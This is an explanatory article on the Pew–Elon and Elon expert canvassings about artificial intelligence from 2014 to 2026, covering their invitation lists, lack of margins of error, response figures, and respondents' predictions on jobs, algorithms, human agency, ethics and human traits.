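# Janna Anderson's expert canvassings on artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2025: themes and influence

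## How the canvassings work and who answers them

Since 2004 Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie have repeatedly asked technologists, scholars, business people and activists how digital technology will affect people's lives in the decade or two ahead. Anderson is a professor of communications at Elon University in North Carolina. Rainie led research on the internet and technology at the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, for 24 years before joining her at Elon in 2023. Each round, which they call a canvassing, is an open call to invited experts, and the answers represent only the people who replied. Their first report devoted to artificial intelligence (AI) came out in August 2014 and was about jobs. Eight more rounds on AI or algorithms had followed by early 2026.

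Over those twelve years the respondents' worries moved from employment and algorithms to ethics, then to control over decisions, and most recently to human capacities such as deep thinking and empathy. Anderson and Rainie rarely asked the same question twice, and many of the people they asked in 2026 were not on their list in 2014, so the shift does not necessarily mean that experts changed their minds.

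### From Pew to Elon

The partnership began with a visit in 2000, when Rainie suggested to two Elon faculty members, Anderson and Constance Ledoux Book, that they collect early predictions about the internet. Rainie had recently come to Pew from *U.S. News & World Report*. Anderson had trained in journalism and joined Elon in January 1999, and Book is now the university's president. According to Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet*, Rainie took the idea from Ithiel de Sola Pool's *Forecasting the Telephone*. Elon's researchers then built a database of more than 4,000 predictions made in public media between 1990 and 1995.

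In 2004 Anderson and Rainie moved from studying old forecasts to collecting new ones, and ran their first canvassing. Pew funded the work at first, and Rainie later led it jointly with Anderson, according to *Lee Rainie*, a staff profile from the Imagining the Digital Future Center. The partnership produced 16 canvassings and 48 reports, according to a brochure from the center.

The joint Pew–Elon reports ended when Rainie moved from Pew to Elon. Elon renamed its Imagining the Internet Center the Imagining the Digital Future Center and made him director. Anderson, who had run the old center since 2000, stayed as co-founder and senior researcher. The center has issued the reports alone since February 2024. The first of these added a poll of the American public alongside the canvassing, according to Elon University's *The Imagining the Digital Future Center*.

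Anderson produced the canvassings with other researchers. Aaron Smith of Pew was the first of three authors on the 2014 report. Pew credited Anderson and Rainie (2023) as primary researchers for the last joint report, *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes*. The preferred citation for the first Elon report, *A New Age of Enlightenment*, is Rainie and Anderson (2024). The researchers choose the questions, quotations and themes, while the respondents make the predictions, speaking for themselves and not for their employers.

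### From the invitation to the essay themes

A canvassing starts with a database of names. The earliest entries are people whom Elon's researchers identified in 2003 as having made public predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995. The researchers also include people from earlier rounds and recruit new ones to suit the subject. For the 2020 round on ethics, they added specialists in digital health and AI ethics, according to Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021). For the winter 2025–26 round on resilience, they invited scholars of resilience, along with AI executives, researchers and critics, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*. Because the subject and the invitation list changed together, it is hard to attribute a shift in the answers to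 either one.

Many invitees come from bodies that set the internet's technical standards or debate its governance, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, the Internet Society and the UN's Internet Governance Forum. They receive a link to a web questionnaire, which stays open for roughly four to eight weeks. The first AI round went to a wider group. *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (Smith, Anderson and Rainie, 2014) describes three audiences: the database, email lists for internet scholars and activists, and Pew's own mailing list, whose readers follow technology closely. Through early 2023 the invitations went to "experts and members of the interested public". The researchers also encourage invitees to forward the link, so some respondents get it from a friend or colleague.

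Most questionnaires open with a few closed questions. In several rounds, the main one offered two opposed answers and no middle or "don't know" option. Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018) gives one example, on whether AI would leave most people better off. *The Future of Human Agency*, also from Pew, gives another, on whether people would easily stay in control of decisions. In the 2016 round on algorithms, Pew reported, respondents could also answer that good and bad effects would be about even. The Elon questionnaires are longer. In autumn 2023, Rainie and Anderson asked about AI's effect on 25 aspects of life, from privacy to warfare, before they asked for an essay.

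Essays fill most of each report, and the questions asked before them may well influence what respondents write. For *Being Human in 2035*, the Imagining the Digital Future Center first asked respondents to rate the likely effect of AI on twelve human traits. The essay prompt that followed referred to those ratings and suggested 500 to 1,000 words in the style of an op-ed. A year later the center asked about eight dimensions of resilience, left the answers out of the report, and conceded that the list might have been on respondents' minds as they wrote. So when essayists in these rounds dwell on empathy or a sense of purpose, they are partly using terms the questionnaire gave them. In the winter of 2022–23, respondents answered two open questions first, on the best and worst changes to come, and then a single closed question about mood, according to Pew Research Center's *As AI Spreads, Experts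 Predict the Best and Worst Changes*.

Finally, the researchers lightly edit some answers and sort the essays into themes. The 2024 report had five, including the fear that AI could greatly enfeeble humanity. In 2026 the researchers also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to suggest themes in more than 300 pages of answers, though they describe the help as slight. Of the 197 essay writers who answered a question about their own use of these models, 74% said they had not used one, 19% had used one somewhat, and 7% had relied on one enough to make a significant difference.

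Anderson and Rainie don't set out coding rules in their methods pages, and they use phrases such as "a large share of these experts" instead of counts. The themes are best read as an informed editor's interpretation of the essays. Readers can check that interpretation for most of the Pew–Elon rounds, because Elon has posted the complete credited and anonymous answers online.

### Why there is no margin of error

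To calculate a margin of error, pollsters need to know each person's chance of entering the sample. NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, explains that they draw at random from a list that covers the population, such as a national file of addresses, which lets them calculate how far their result is likely to differ from the true figure by chance.

Nobody has a list of the world's technology experts. Anderson and Rainie invite people they know of, and those people decide whether to answer. The result is a nonrandom sample, meaning that it was not drawn by chance from a defined population, and its percentages cannot be projected to anyone else. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, holds that reporting a margin of sampling error for such volunteers "is misleading", a line that the pollster Gary Langer (2026)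 quoted at its conference in May. Commercial panels of volunteers often try to correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily until the group resembles the population in age, sex and other traits. The *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* describes several such methods, but they require a known population, and there is none for "technology experts". A group of 2,551 volunteers does not necessarily represent expert opinion in general any better than a group of 301.

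The February 2024 report includes both a public poll and a canvassing of 328 experts. The research firm Ipsos polled 1,021 adults from a panel it had recruited by randomly selecting telephone numbers and addresses, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Rainie and Anderson give no margin of error for the expert canvassing.

### The nine rounds

The table sets out the AI rounds. "Replied" means that a person answered at least one question anywhere in the canvassing.

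| Report | Fieldwork | Invited | Replied | Replies per 100 invitations | In North America | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, August 2014 | Nov. 25, 2013–Jan. 13, 2014 | 12,000+ | 2,551 | 21 | 84% | Smith and colleagues |
| Algorithms, February 2017 | July 1–Aug. 12, 2016 | nearly 8,000 | 1,537 | 19 | 80% | Pew Research Center |
| AI and the future of humans, December 2018 | July 4–Aug. 6, 2018 | 10,000+ | 985 | 10 | 70% | Pew Research Center |
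| Ethical AI design, June 2021 | June 30–July 27, 2020 | 10,000+ | 602 | 6 | 77% | Pew Research Center |
| Human agency, February 2023 | June 29–Aug. 8, 2022 | 10,000+ | 540 | 5 | 73% | Pew Research Center |
| Best and worst changes, June 2023 | Dec. 27, 2022–Feb. 21, 2023 | 10,000+ | 305 | 3 | 72% | Pew Research Center |
| AI by 2040, February 2024 | Oct. 4–Nov. 6, 2023 | 2,000 | 328 | 16 | 62% | Rainie and Anderson |
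| Being human, 2025 | Dec. 27, 2024–Feb. 1, 2025 | 2,000+ | 301 | 15 | 64% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
| Resilience, 2026 | Dec. 26, 2025–Feb. 12, 2026 | 4,000+ | 386 | 10 | 62% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |

The fifth column is a rough measure of return, not a true response rate. A true response rate needs a fixed list of eligible people, which nonprobability samples lack, as OPRE (2024), a research office in the US Department of Health and Human Services, points out. The invitation totals here are round numbers. People who got the link from a colleague are counted in the replies but not in the invitations, and someone who answered one question and left counts the same as someone who wrote a thousand words.

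The response rate fell from 21% to 3%, then rose to 16% within months. It rose because Elon invited about a fifth as many people as Pew and Elon had before and received almost the same number of answers (328, compared with 305), not because experts had become keener. More than half of the 2,000 people Elon invited were new to the database that autumn. The center added more than 1,000 names in late 2024 and another 2,000 in the second half of 2025, so around half of the people invited to each of the three Elon rounds were recent additions.

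The total number of respondents to a canvassing also overstates how many people answered any one question. Of the 2,551 who took part in the first round, nearly 1,900 answered the question about AI and jobs, one of eight on the form. In 2016, the question about algorithms was answered by 1,302 of 1,537 respondents, and 728 explained their answer. The Elon rounds were smaller. In autumn 2023, 328 people replied, of whom 251 answered closed questions and 166 wrote the essay.

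### Who the respondents are

Most respondents are North American, though their share fell from 84% in the first round to 62% in the latest. Every figure after 2016 leaves out people who skipped the question about themselves, which only 519 of 985 respondents answered in 2018. The number who answered it in 2020 is unclear, because Pew gave it as both 65% of respondents and 591 people, but 65% of the 602 respondents is 391. Men outnumbered women by 70% to 30% in 2020 and by 75% to 24% in 2022.

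Academics are the largest occupational group. From 2018 through autumn 2023, between 33% and 37% of those who gave an occupation chose "professor/teacher", and another 14% to 17% chose "research scientist". Futurists and consultants made up 13% to 18%. Professors may also have answered the two earlier rounds, but the breakdowns for those rounds have no category for teachers. "Other" accounted for 33% in the first round and 25% in the second, then fell to 13% once the category appeared.

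The canvassings include few people who build AI systems. "Technology developers or administrators", a category that includes anyone who writes software or runs a network, never passed 14% and were usually below 10%. A handful of people on the published lists come from the AI field. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, answered in the winter of 2022–23, as did Douwe Kiela, a former head of research at the AI company Hugging Face. The 2026 essayists include Nisan Stiennon, formerly of OpenAI, and the safety researcher David Krueger. But the group's expertise is mostly in the internet and its social effects, so the canvassings differ from surveys that sample AI researchers.

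About half of the respondents chose to remain anonymous in the first round and in 2018, and more than half did in 2016. For later rounds, the researchers report only "a large number" or "a number". Anonymous respondents may describe their background, but nobody outside the project can track them from one round to the next.

Some experts are listed as respondents in the reports of several rounds. Henning Schulzrinne, a Columbia University professor and member of the Internet Hall of Fame, is on all nine lists. The consultant Barry Chudakov and the futurist Jamais Cascio are on every list but the first. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's founders and a vice president at Google, is on seven, as is the programmer Seth Finkelstein, who has been on every one since 2018. John Markoff, for many years a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, and Jonathan Grudin, long a researcher at Microsoft,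 are each on five, with a gap for Markoff between 2018 and 2025. The social scientist danah boyd was on the first five lists and the futurist Amy Webb on the first four, and neither has appeared since. Judging by their listed job titles, none of these nine people builds AI systems for a living.

Respondents' essays are the best evidence of whether individuals changed their minds, but the lists of named respondents are an incomplete record of who took part. Through 2024 the lists were selections of "key respondents", and the two latest name only people who wrote essays. Someone missing from a list may have answered anonymously or answered only the closed questions.

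## Jobs, algorithms, agency and ethics: the reports of 2014 to 2021

### The jobs question of 2014

In the first AI question, Anderson, Rainie and Smith asked whether "networked, automated, artificial intelligence (AI) applications and robotic devices" would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Smith and colleagues reported that 48% of respondents said yes and 52% said no.

Both groups expected robots and software to take over much existing work and thought schools were preparing people badly for the work that would be left. They disagreed about whether enough new work would appear.

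Those who said no relied mostly on history. Vint Cerf wrote that technology had created more jobs than it destroyed in the past, and that somebody would have to make and service the new devices. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, explained that automation lowers prices, which raises demand for goods and services, and companies hire people to meet that demand. Other respondents in Smith and colleagues' report thought 2025 was too soon. David Clark, a senior research scientist at MIT, did not expect autonomous devices to be truly autonomous within 12 years. William Schrader, who co-founded the early internet provider PSINet, predicted that society would not yet allow self-driving vehicles to roam freely, partly because of the jobs they would eliminate.

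A sizeable number of respondents expected people to keep some jobs because of their empathy, creativity, judgment and critical thinking. The psychologist Pamela Rutledge said that an app can dial your mother's number and send her flowers but cannot connect with her emotionally. Jamais Cascio, who expected machines to destroy more jobs than they created, also made an exception for teachers, nurses and others whose work depends on empathy. Women have traditionally done many of those jobs, so he wondered what role men would have. The first report therefore already covered human capacities, the subject of the 2025 report, but as a source of job security rather than as something AI might weaken. Some of this confidence now looks misplaced. Celia Pearce of the Georgia Institute of Technology listed storytelling and communication among the things that computers would never fully achieve, but by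 2026 some of the people who wrote essays for the canvassing were getting help from language models.

The respondents who said yes thought this wave of automation would be faster and broader than earlier ones, and some predicted riots. Tom Standage, digital editor of *The Economist*, argued that previous revolutions had given people more time to retrain and had moved them from one kind of unskilled work to another, whereas robots and AI also threatened some skilled work. A lawyer reported that software was already replacing some of the thousands of people who review documents in legal cases. Justin Reich, then a fellow at Harvard, was less sure that jobs would disappear altogether, but expected those that remained to be lower paid and less secure.

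Both answers were more moderate than these essays suggest. Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, appears among those who said yes, although he expected the net loss to be "fairly small". Smith and colleagues described the 52% who said no as expecting a neutral to positive effect, so a "no" did not necessarily mean job growth. Rainie and Anderson (2017) later wrote in *The Future of Jobs and Jobs Training* that 52% had said more jobs would be created than lost, a stronger claim than those respondents had made.

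### Objections to the question and the experts

Some respondents objected to having to choose. John Markoff complained that the form did not allow the answer he believed accurate, "too hard to predict". He expected a vast displacement of labor within a decade, but doubted that anyone 15 years earlier would have foreseen search engine optimization as a significant line of work. Rui Correia, founding director of the nonprofit Netday Namibia, wanted to answer "maybe" because he thought the effect would depend on each region's economy and schooling.

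Smith and colleagues had to place undecided respondents somewhere. They quoted Markoff in support of the optimists' argument that technology creates new industries, and they put Bob Ubell of New York University, who thought it "far too soon to tell", in the chapter on people who expected a neutral or positive effect. It isn't clear how many others were undecided, but fewer than 100 of them among the 52% would account for the whole gap between the two sides.

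In *A critical review of Pew's survey on automation and jobs* (The Question Concerning Technology, 2014), Doug Hill, who writes about the philosophy of technology, called Markoff's remark the smartest in the report but argued that some of the other respondents had no genuine expertise on the subject. He also objected that the new jobs the optimists named were often in programming or engineering, where people would increasingly be working to eliminate other people's jobs.

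Hill acknowledged that the researchers had warned against treating their results as a poll, which Smith and colleagues did on the first page of their findings and again in their account of the method. But Hill's point was about what the respondents knew, which caveats about sampling don't address. Even a random sample of internet engineers would not be a sample of people who study labor markets. Of the 30 key respondents listed in the report, only Hal Varian of Google and Michael Kende are identified as economists. The engineers could help predict how soon the machines would work, which was half of the problem, but most of them were educated outsiders on how employers and workers would respond.

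### The jobs forecast after 2025

The most alarming predictions have not come true in the United States. Some respondents had expected masses of people with no prospect of work. In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.0%, and 59.3% of people aged 16 and over had a job, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reproduces figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures are from the year after the forecast's end date, but a large, permanently jobless class would be unlikely to have disappeared by then.

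But employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A single month is poor evidence about AI, partly because the figures can be revised later. In the same release, the bureau lowered its figure for September from a gain of 60,000 jobs to 3,000.

None of this settles the question people answered in 2014, which was whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created. Total employment also depends on population growth, interest rates, trade, government spending and, in this period, a pandemic. Suppose that AI and robots displaced 3 million jobs and created 2 million, while the rest of the economy added 10 million. Employment would rise by 9 million, but the correct answer would still be "yes". If the first two figures were reversed, employment would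 rise by 11 million and the correct answer would be "no", so a rise in total employment isn't enough to answer the question. To isolate the effect of AI, one would need to know how many people would have been working in 2025 without it.

Several of the people quoted by Smith and colleagues foresaw the difficulty. The policy analyst Marjory Blumenthal noted that economic shocks such as the oil price increases of the 1970s can dwarf the effects of technology. An anonymous computer scientist from Princeton expected more new jobs than lost ones, but thought the new jobs would be too scattered to attribute easily to robots. Losses can be equally hard to trace. Paul Saffo, a forecaster who taught at Stanford, worried most about jobs that employers would never create because a machine did the work from the start. Mike Osswald, a vice president at Hanson Inc., expected businesses to move older workers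 to other tasks and stop hiring younger ones. In both cases nobody loses a job, so the change would not appear in a count of layoffs.

Data on hiring and unemployment would offer a more direct test, but the evidence there is suggestive at best. Ma (2025), in *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers*, reported that unemployed Americans from non-routine cognitive occupations, which include many professional jobs, outnumbered those from non-routine manual occupations for the first time. That fits the fear, common in 2014, that automation would reach office work. It could also happen without AI, however, because office workers tend to make up a larger share of the unemployed as they become a larger share of the workforce.

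The research group Equitable Growth, in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, concluded that existing federal data cannot show conclusively whether AI is changing the US labor market. Federal surveys often ask companies only whether they use AI, and do not connect the answers to what happened to the companies' workers. Predictions of mass unemployment by 2025 were wrong, at least for the United States. The narrower prediction made by the 48% can't be judged yet, so Markoff's answer has held up better than either of the two answers offered on the form.

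### Algorithms in 2017

In the summer of 2016 Anderson and Rainie turned to algorithms, the instructions that software follows when it ranks search results or scores a loan application. They asked whether the "net overall effect of algorithms" over the next decade would be "positive for individuals and society or negative for individuals and society". Pew Research Center reported in February 2017 that 38% of respondents expected the positives to outweigh the negatives, 37% expected the reverse, and 25% expected an even balance.

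The third option was an improvement on 2014, but choosing it still meant making a prediction. It did not suit someone like Cindy Cohn, executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In Pew Research Center's *Theme 1* (2017), she doubted that anyone could assign algorithms an overall "good" or "bad".

The optimists tended to compare algorithms with people. In Pew Research Center's *Theme 2*, Jason Hong of Carnegie Mellon University argued that thousands of years of history had shown how limited human judgment is. An anonymous researcher at Microsoft thought that the benefits of web search and genome sequencing alone outweighed all the harms of algorithms. David Karger, a computer scientist at MIT, thought discrimination was solvable because people who want algorithms that do not discriminate will be able to design them. Demian Perry, who ran mobile products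 at the broadcaster NPR, was more measured. His team used algorithms to predict which programs a listener would like, but had yet to find one that it trusted to pick the most important news.

Perry saw algorithms as a way to make decisions at scale, which at least makes the decisions consistent. The pessimists worried that a wrong decision would be repeated just as consistently. The law professor Frank Pasquale, also in Pew Research Center's account, estimated that faulty or unfairly processed credit data could cost an average borrower tens of thousands of dollars over a lifetime. According to Pew Research Center's *Theme 4* (2017), respondents traced bias both to programmers, who build in their own values, and to limits in the data. Pew Research Center's *Theme 5* describes others who expected algorithms to widen the gap between people who are well connected and people who are not, and to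 keep readers in political echo chambers.

Some respondents still feared job losses, although jobs had become one concern among several. The follow-up question listed health care, consumer choice, news and education, but some respondents wrote about unemployment. In Pew Research Center's *Theme 6* (2017), Michael Dyer, an AI specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, predicted that software would replace workers at every level of education within 20 years. Several others called for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The smaller place for jobs in the 2017 report is weak evidence that respondents had become less worried about them, because the researchers had changed the subject.

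Respondents also feared that people would lose skills as software took over their decisions. Elon University's *Code-Dependent*, a summary of the report, lists this under the loss of humanity and human judgment, the first of its four themes of concern. Bart Knijnenburg of Clemson University thought following an algorithm's advice would become too convenient to resist. The futurist Amali De Silva-Mitchell, quoted in WVTF's *Will Algorithms Erode Our Decision-Making Skills?* (2017), predicted that most people would lose the ability to make complex decisions and that innovation would be left to an elite.

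The job-training report of May 2017 also came from the same summer's questions. Rainie and Anderson found that 70% of respondents expected new programs to emerge by 2026 that could successfully train large numbers of workers for future jobs.

### Agency and dependence in 2018

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) asked a broader and more complicated question, about how AI would affect people by 2030. Of the respondents, 63% said it would most likely "enhance human capacities and empower them", so that most people would be better off than in 2018. The other 37% said it would most likely "lessen human autonomy and agency to such an extent" that most people would not be better off.

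Each option combined an outcome with a cause, so a respondent who expected unemployment to leave most people worse off, but with their autonomy intact, had no accurate answer to choose. "Not better off" also covers people whose lives stay about the same, so the 37% cannot be read as the share who expected AI to make life worse.

The 63% also had worries. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, thought it more likely than not that people would use AI to make the world better, and believed they could virtually eliminate global poverty. He added that the same technology could concentrate wealth and power and produce more horrifying weapons. Greg Shannon of Carnegie Mellon expected improvements to outnumber harms by four to one at first but by only two to one in the long run. Many of the hopeful answers were about diagnosis, care for older people and public health.

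Anderson and colleagues sorted the concerns into five groups. All but the last had clear forerunners in the 2014 or 2017 reports.

| Concern in 2018 | What respondents feared | Forerunners |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency | People hand decisions to systems they do not understand and lose control over their lives | 2017: code replaces humans in decision-making |
| Data abuse | Companies and governments use data for profit and power | 2017: algorithms manipulate people, and companies' data collection shapes what they see |
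| Job loss | Automation widens economic divides and causes upheaval | 2014: the main subject; 2017: one of four themes of concern |
| Dependence lock-in | People lose the ability to think for themselves, act without machines and deal with others | 2017: humans lose skills and local intelligence |
| Mayhem | Autonomous weapons, cybercrime and propaganda cause deaths and destabilize societies | 2014: scattered remarks about robotic policing and weapons |

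Human control and human skills were thus prominent themes well before they became the main subject of the 2023 and 2025 reports. The wording of the 2018 question probably contributed, since it mentioned autonomy and agency, and respondents read in its introduction that analysts expected people to become "even more dependent" on AI. The 2016 question mentioned social engineering and discrimination, but not autonomy, agency or dependence on AI. The fears about lost judgment and skills that respondents expressed in summer 2016 are therefore better evidence than the 2018 answers of what was already on people's minds.

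### Amy Webb's change of mind

Amy Webb, a futurist who advises companies on strategy, answered in each of the first three rounds and became more pessimistic about employment. In 2014 she rejected the idea that technology would permanently displace most of the workforce. She told Smith and colleagues that jobs would move to other sectors and that companies would still need people for packaging, assembly and sales, as well as many coders. Four years later, in the report by Anderson and colleagues, she called it "a difficult truth" that AI would eventually put a large number of people permanently out of work. She thought that baby boomers and the oldest members of Generation X would struggle most to retrain.

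The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. "A large number" of people can be far short of a majority of the workforce, and by 2018 Webb was describing a transition of 50 years or more rather than one that ended in 2025. She also still expected new kinds of work, such as farming jobs that require skill with large data sets. But she had gone from reassuring readers about permanent unemployment to warning them of it, even though the 2018 question had not mentioned jobs. Her answers show a change of mind more clearly than the percentages do, although she is only one case.

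She had sounded gloomier in a 2017 answer quoted by Elon University. She wrote that a more dystopian future was already unfolding, with banks turning away borrowers and insurers refusing people cover. She blamed the limited worldview of a mostly white and male group of programmers, and noted that their work had no standard ethical requirements.

### Ethics in 2021

In the next round, held in the summer of 2020, respondents considered whether by 2030 "most of the AI systems being used by organizations of all sorts" would "employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good". Pew Research Center reported in June 2021 that 68% answered no and 32% answered yes.

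The doubters argued that cultures disagree about what is ethical and that the people who build AI systems get little formal training in ethics. They also said that powerful companies and governments control the technology and have other priorities, that many systems are too opaque for outsiders to find abuses, and that the race between the United States and China takes priority over ethics. Mike Godwin, a former general counsel of the Wikimedia Foundation, expected governments to move slowly until some public abuse of AI forced them to act, probably with a patchwork of rules for particular uses. Cascio expected the vast majority of AI systems to be used where ethical questions arise only indirectly, even if the results could be harmful. He wrote that nobody would program a high-speed trading system to consider the ethical results of buying a stock.

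Some hopeful respondents saw a consensus forming around principles borrowed from medical ethics, including doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. Others trusted markets and courts to drive out the worst systems, and expected slower industries to copy those that adopted good rules first. The Stanford economist Marcel Fafchamps thought critics often blamed the wrong party. If an algorithm recommends jail for large numbers of poor young men, he argued, it is applying laws that voters chose. But he did see a loss in replacing judges, who tend to give first offenders a second chance even when the software predicts they will offend again.

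Pew Research Center cautioned that the answers dated from the first summer of the pandemic, before vaccines and the US presidential election. The question's wording probably affected the answers more than the timing did. "Most" systems and "primarily" the public good were a demanding standard, and a company that used AI carefully but mainly to make money would not meet it. The report's subtitle went further than the closed question, attributing to "a majority" the worry that AI would focus on profits and social control, though the question had mentioned neither.

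The 68% from 2020 and the 37% from 2018 come from different questions, so they don't show that experts turned against AI in those two years. Someone who expected commercial AI to leave most people better off, but not to put the public good first, could have given the hopeful answer in 2018 and the doubtful one in 2020 without changing their mind.

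## Human control and human capacities: the reports of 2023 to 2026

### Control over decisions

In the summer of 2022 Anderson and Rainie asked whether AI systems would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions in their lives by 2035. Pew Research Center reported in February 2023 that 56% of the 540 respondents said no and 44% said yes. The respondents had finished answering in early August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so ChatGPT can't have caused their worry, though people reading the results probably had chatbots in mind.

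The doubters mostly pointed to the owners of the technology and the habits of its users. Christopher Savage, an expert on regulation in Washington, thought a good system could in theory help people make rational decisions under risk, but he suspected that most systems would come from organizations that wanted to steer those decisions. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science at the University of North Carolina, recalled that people once learned to write careful database queries. Now, he said, they shout a few words at a voice assistant and mostly take what they get. He added that people can override the defaults, but the evidence shows that they don't.

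Rob Atkinson, who had defended automation in the 2014 report, was again unworried. Pew Research Center quoted him as saying that a company whose decision-making system does not improve people's lives will be unable to sell it. That argument is reasonable for products people choose for themselves, but weaker when an employer uses software to screen job applicants, because the employer is the customer and the applicants have no say in the purchase. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, relied on the law instead. He expected governments to set high standards for human oversight within a decade and to shut down systems that fell short.

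This was another forced choice, and the words "easily" and "most" made it hard to answer yes. One of the most common arguments among the 44% was that there would be both more and less human agency, depending on who owned a system and what it was for, which only partly supports a yes. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought people would be asking which humans were in control, not whether humans were. Jones complained that the researchers had not asked whether any of this would be good for people. People can have less control without being worse off. Sam Lehman-Wilzig of Bar-Ilan University expected people to hand public policy over to algorithms and to be happy about it, once the algorithms were no more biased than politicians. The 56% were therefore predicting how companies would design their products, and some of them may not have minded the outcome.

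### Excitement and concern after ChatGPT

The next canvassing opened four weeks after ChatGPT's release. Anderson and Rainie (2023) reported the results in *Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes in Digital Life by 2035*. Of the respondents, 42% were equally excited and concerned about the changes they expected, 37% were more concerned than excited, and 18% were more excited than concerned. Another 2% were neither excited nor concerned, and 2% expected little real change.

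Anderson and Rainie opened their section on harms with the figure of 79%, which combines the 37% who were mainly concerned with the 42% who were equally excited and concerned. They explained this, but the figure is easy to misread. The blogger bobbuzzard (2023), in *Predictions for Digital Life in 2035*, called it "a whopping 79%" and concluded that the pessimists were in charge. Adding the same 42% to those who were mainly excited gives 60%. It is fairer to say that the mainly concerned outnumbered the mainly excited by two to one, and that the largest group was equally excited and concerned.

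Respondents expected new drugs, medical care suited to each patient, better education and progress on climate change. They also feared blanket surveillance, deepfakes, mass unemployment and the concentration of wealth in a few companies. Some feared much worse, and Anderson and Rainie compared their answers with a statement by technology leaders that AI posed a "risk of extinction", which came out in May 2023, three months after the canvassing had closed. Job losses now appeared under human rights, as a cause of poverty and lost dignity. The questionnaire had told respondents to think about all five areas used as headings, from human rights to health, so the headings reveal little about what was on people's minds.

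David Clark of MIT, who had doubted in 2014 that machines would soon be truly autonomous, was now more concerned with how companies made money from machines than with what the machines could do. He listed several conditions for optimism, including a slower rate of change. He thought it would be best of all if online services charged their users instead of selling advertising.

Elon's first report without Pew, published in February 2024, covered the period to 2040. Elon asked about 25 aspects of life, so respondents could predict gains in some and losses in others instead of giving a single verdict on AI. The report's essayists were writing about AI enfeebling humanity in autumn 2023, more than a year before Elon asked anyone to rate AI's effect on human traits, so the 2025 questionnaire could not have prompted their concern.

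### Twelve human traits in 2025

For the 2025 report, Anderson and Rainie asked how AI would change "the essence of being human" over the next decade. Half the respondents expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure, 23% expected mostly changes for the worse and 16% mostly changes for the better. Another 6% expected little or no change, and 5% did not know. Asked how large the change would be, 61% chose one of the top two answers, "deep and meaningful" or "fundamental, revolutionary".

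They also asked about twelve traits one by one. The table gives the percentages from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The methodology for this report*, starting with the trait where negative answers most exceeded positive ones. It leaves out respondents who did not know.

| Trait | More negative change | More positive change | About equal | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48% | 10% | 24% | 11% |
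| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% | 19% | 14% |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 45% | 12% | 25% | 12% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48% | 16% | 22% | 7% |
| Mental well-being | 45% | 14% | 28% | 8% |
| Deep thinking about complex concepts | 50% | 21% | 21% | 7% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% | 18% | 24% | 14% |
| Individual agency | 44% | 29% | 16% | 8% |
| Metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) | 36% | 27% | 20% | 14% |
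| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30% | 39% | 25% | 3% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 40% | 25% | 3% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% | 23% | 5% |

Respondents leaned negative on nine traits and positive on three, but no more than half agreed on a direction for any trait. Some of the gaps were small. Around 250 to 260 people answered each question, so the optimists' nine-point lead on creativity was about 23 people. Respondents were more evenly divided on agency, the subject of the 2023 report, than on most of the other traits that leaned negative.

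The wording of the question may explain why respondents expected people to get worse at thinking deeply but better at making decisions. The question compared people in a "Humanity-Plus-AI future" with people who did not have advanced AI tools, but it did not specify whether to judge the first group with or without the tools. Someone with a calculator gets more sums right, but may get worse at mental arithmetic. A respondent could easily have judged decision-making with the tools and deep thinking without them.

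Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist at Stanford, told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that most people find mental effort unpleasant most of the time, and that AI that reasons well will let them avoid it. Charles Ess, an emeritus professor of ethics at the University of Oslo, said this could do harm through "deskilling", in which people lose a skill because they stop using it, or "no-skilling", in which they grow up without the chance to acquire it. No-skilling seems harder to repair, because nobody would remember what they were missing. Pamela Wisniewski of Vanderbilt University thought it mattered whether people learned a skill before handing it over to AI. A person who can already summarize a text saves time by having AI do it, whereas a child who has never learned to do it loses some practice in critical thinking.

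The essays were more pessimistic than the ratings. Half of the respondents had expected as much good as bad, yet the center found that an "overwhelming majority" of the essayists concentrated on problems. Very few of them wrote about curiosity growing stronger, although it had the best rating of the twelve. The 191 people who wrote answers may have been more worried than the rest, or may have had more to say about dangers. Readers who know the report only through its quotations will think the group more pessimistic than it was.

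### An essay from each side

Eni Mustafaraj, a computer scientist at Wellesley College, wrote one of the strongest negative essays in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part I Continued*. She recalled that in 2001 the inventor of the World Wide Web and two colleagues imagined software that would book flights and pay bills, leaving people free for creative work and decisions. Instead, companies built AI that writes programs, stories and business plans, the work people had wanted to be free to do. She feared that young people would see no point in learning to do this work. She also expected AI to repeat the history of social media, which began with hopes for democracy and ended, in her view, with anxiety, loneliness and polarization.

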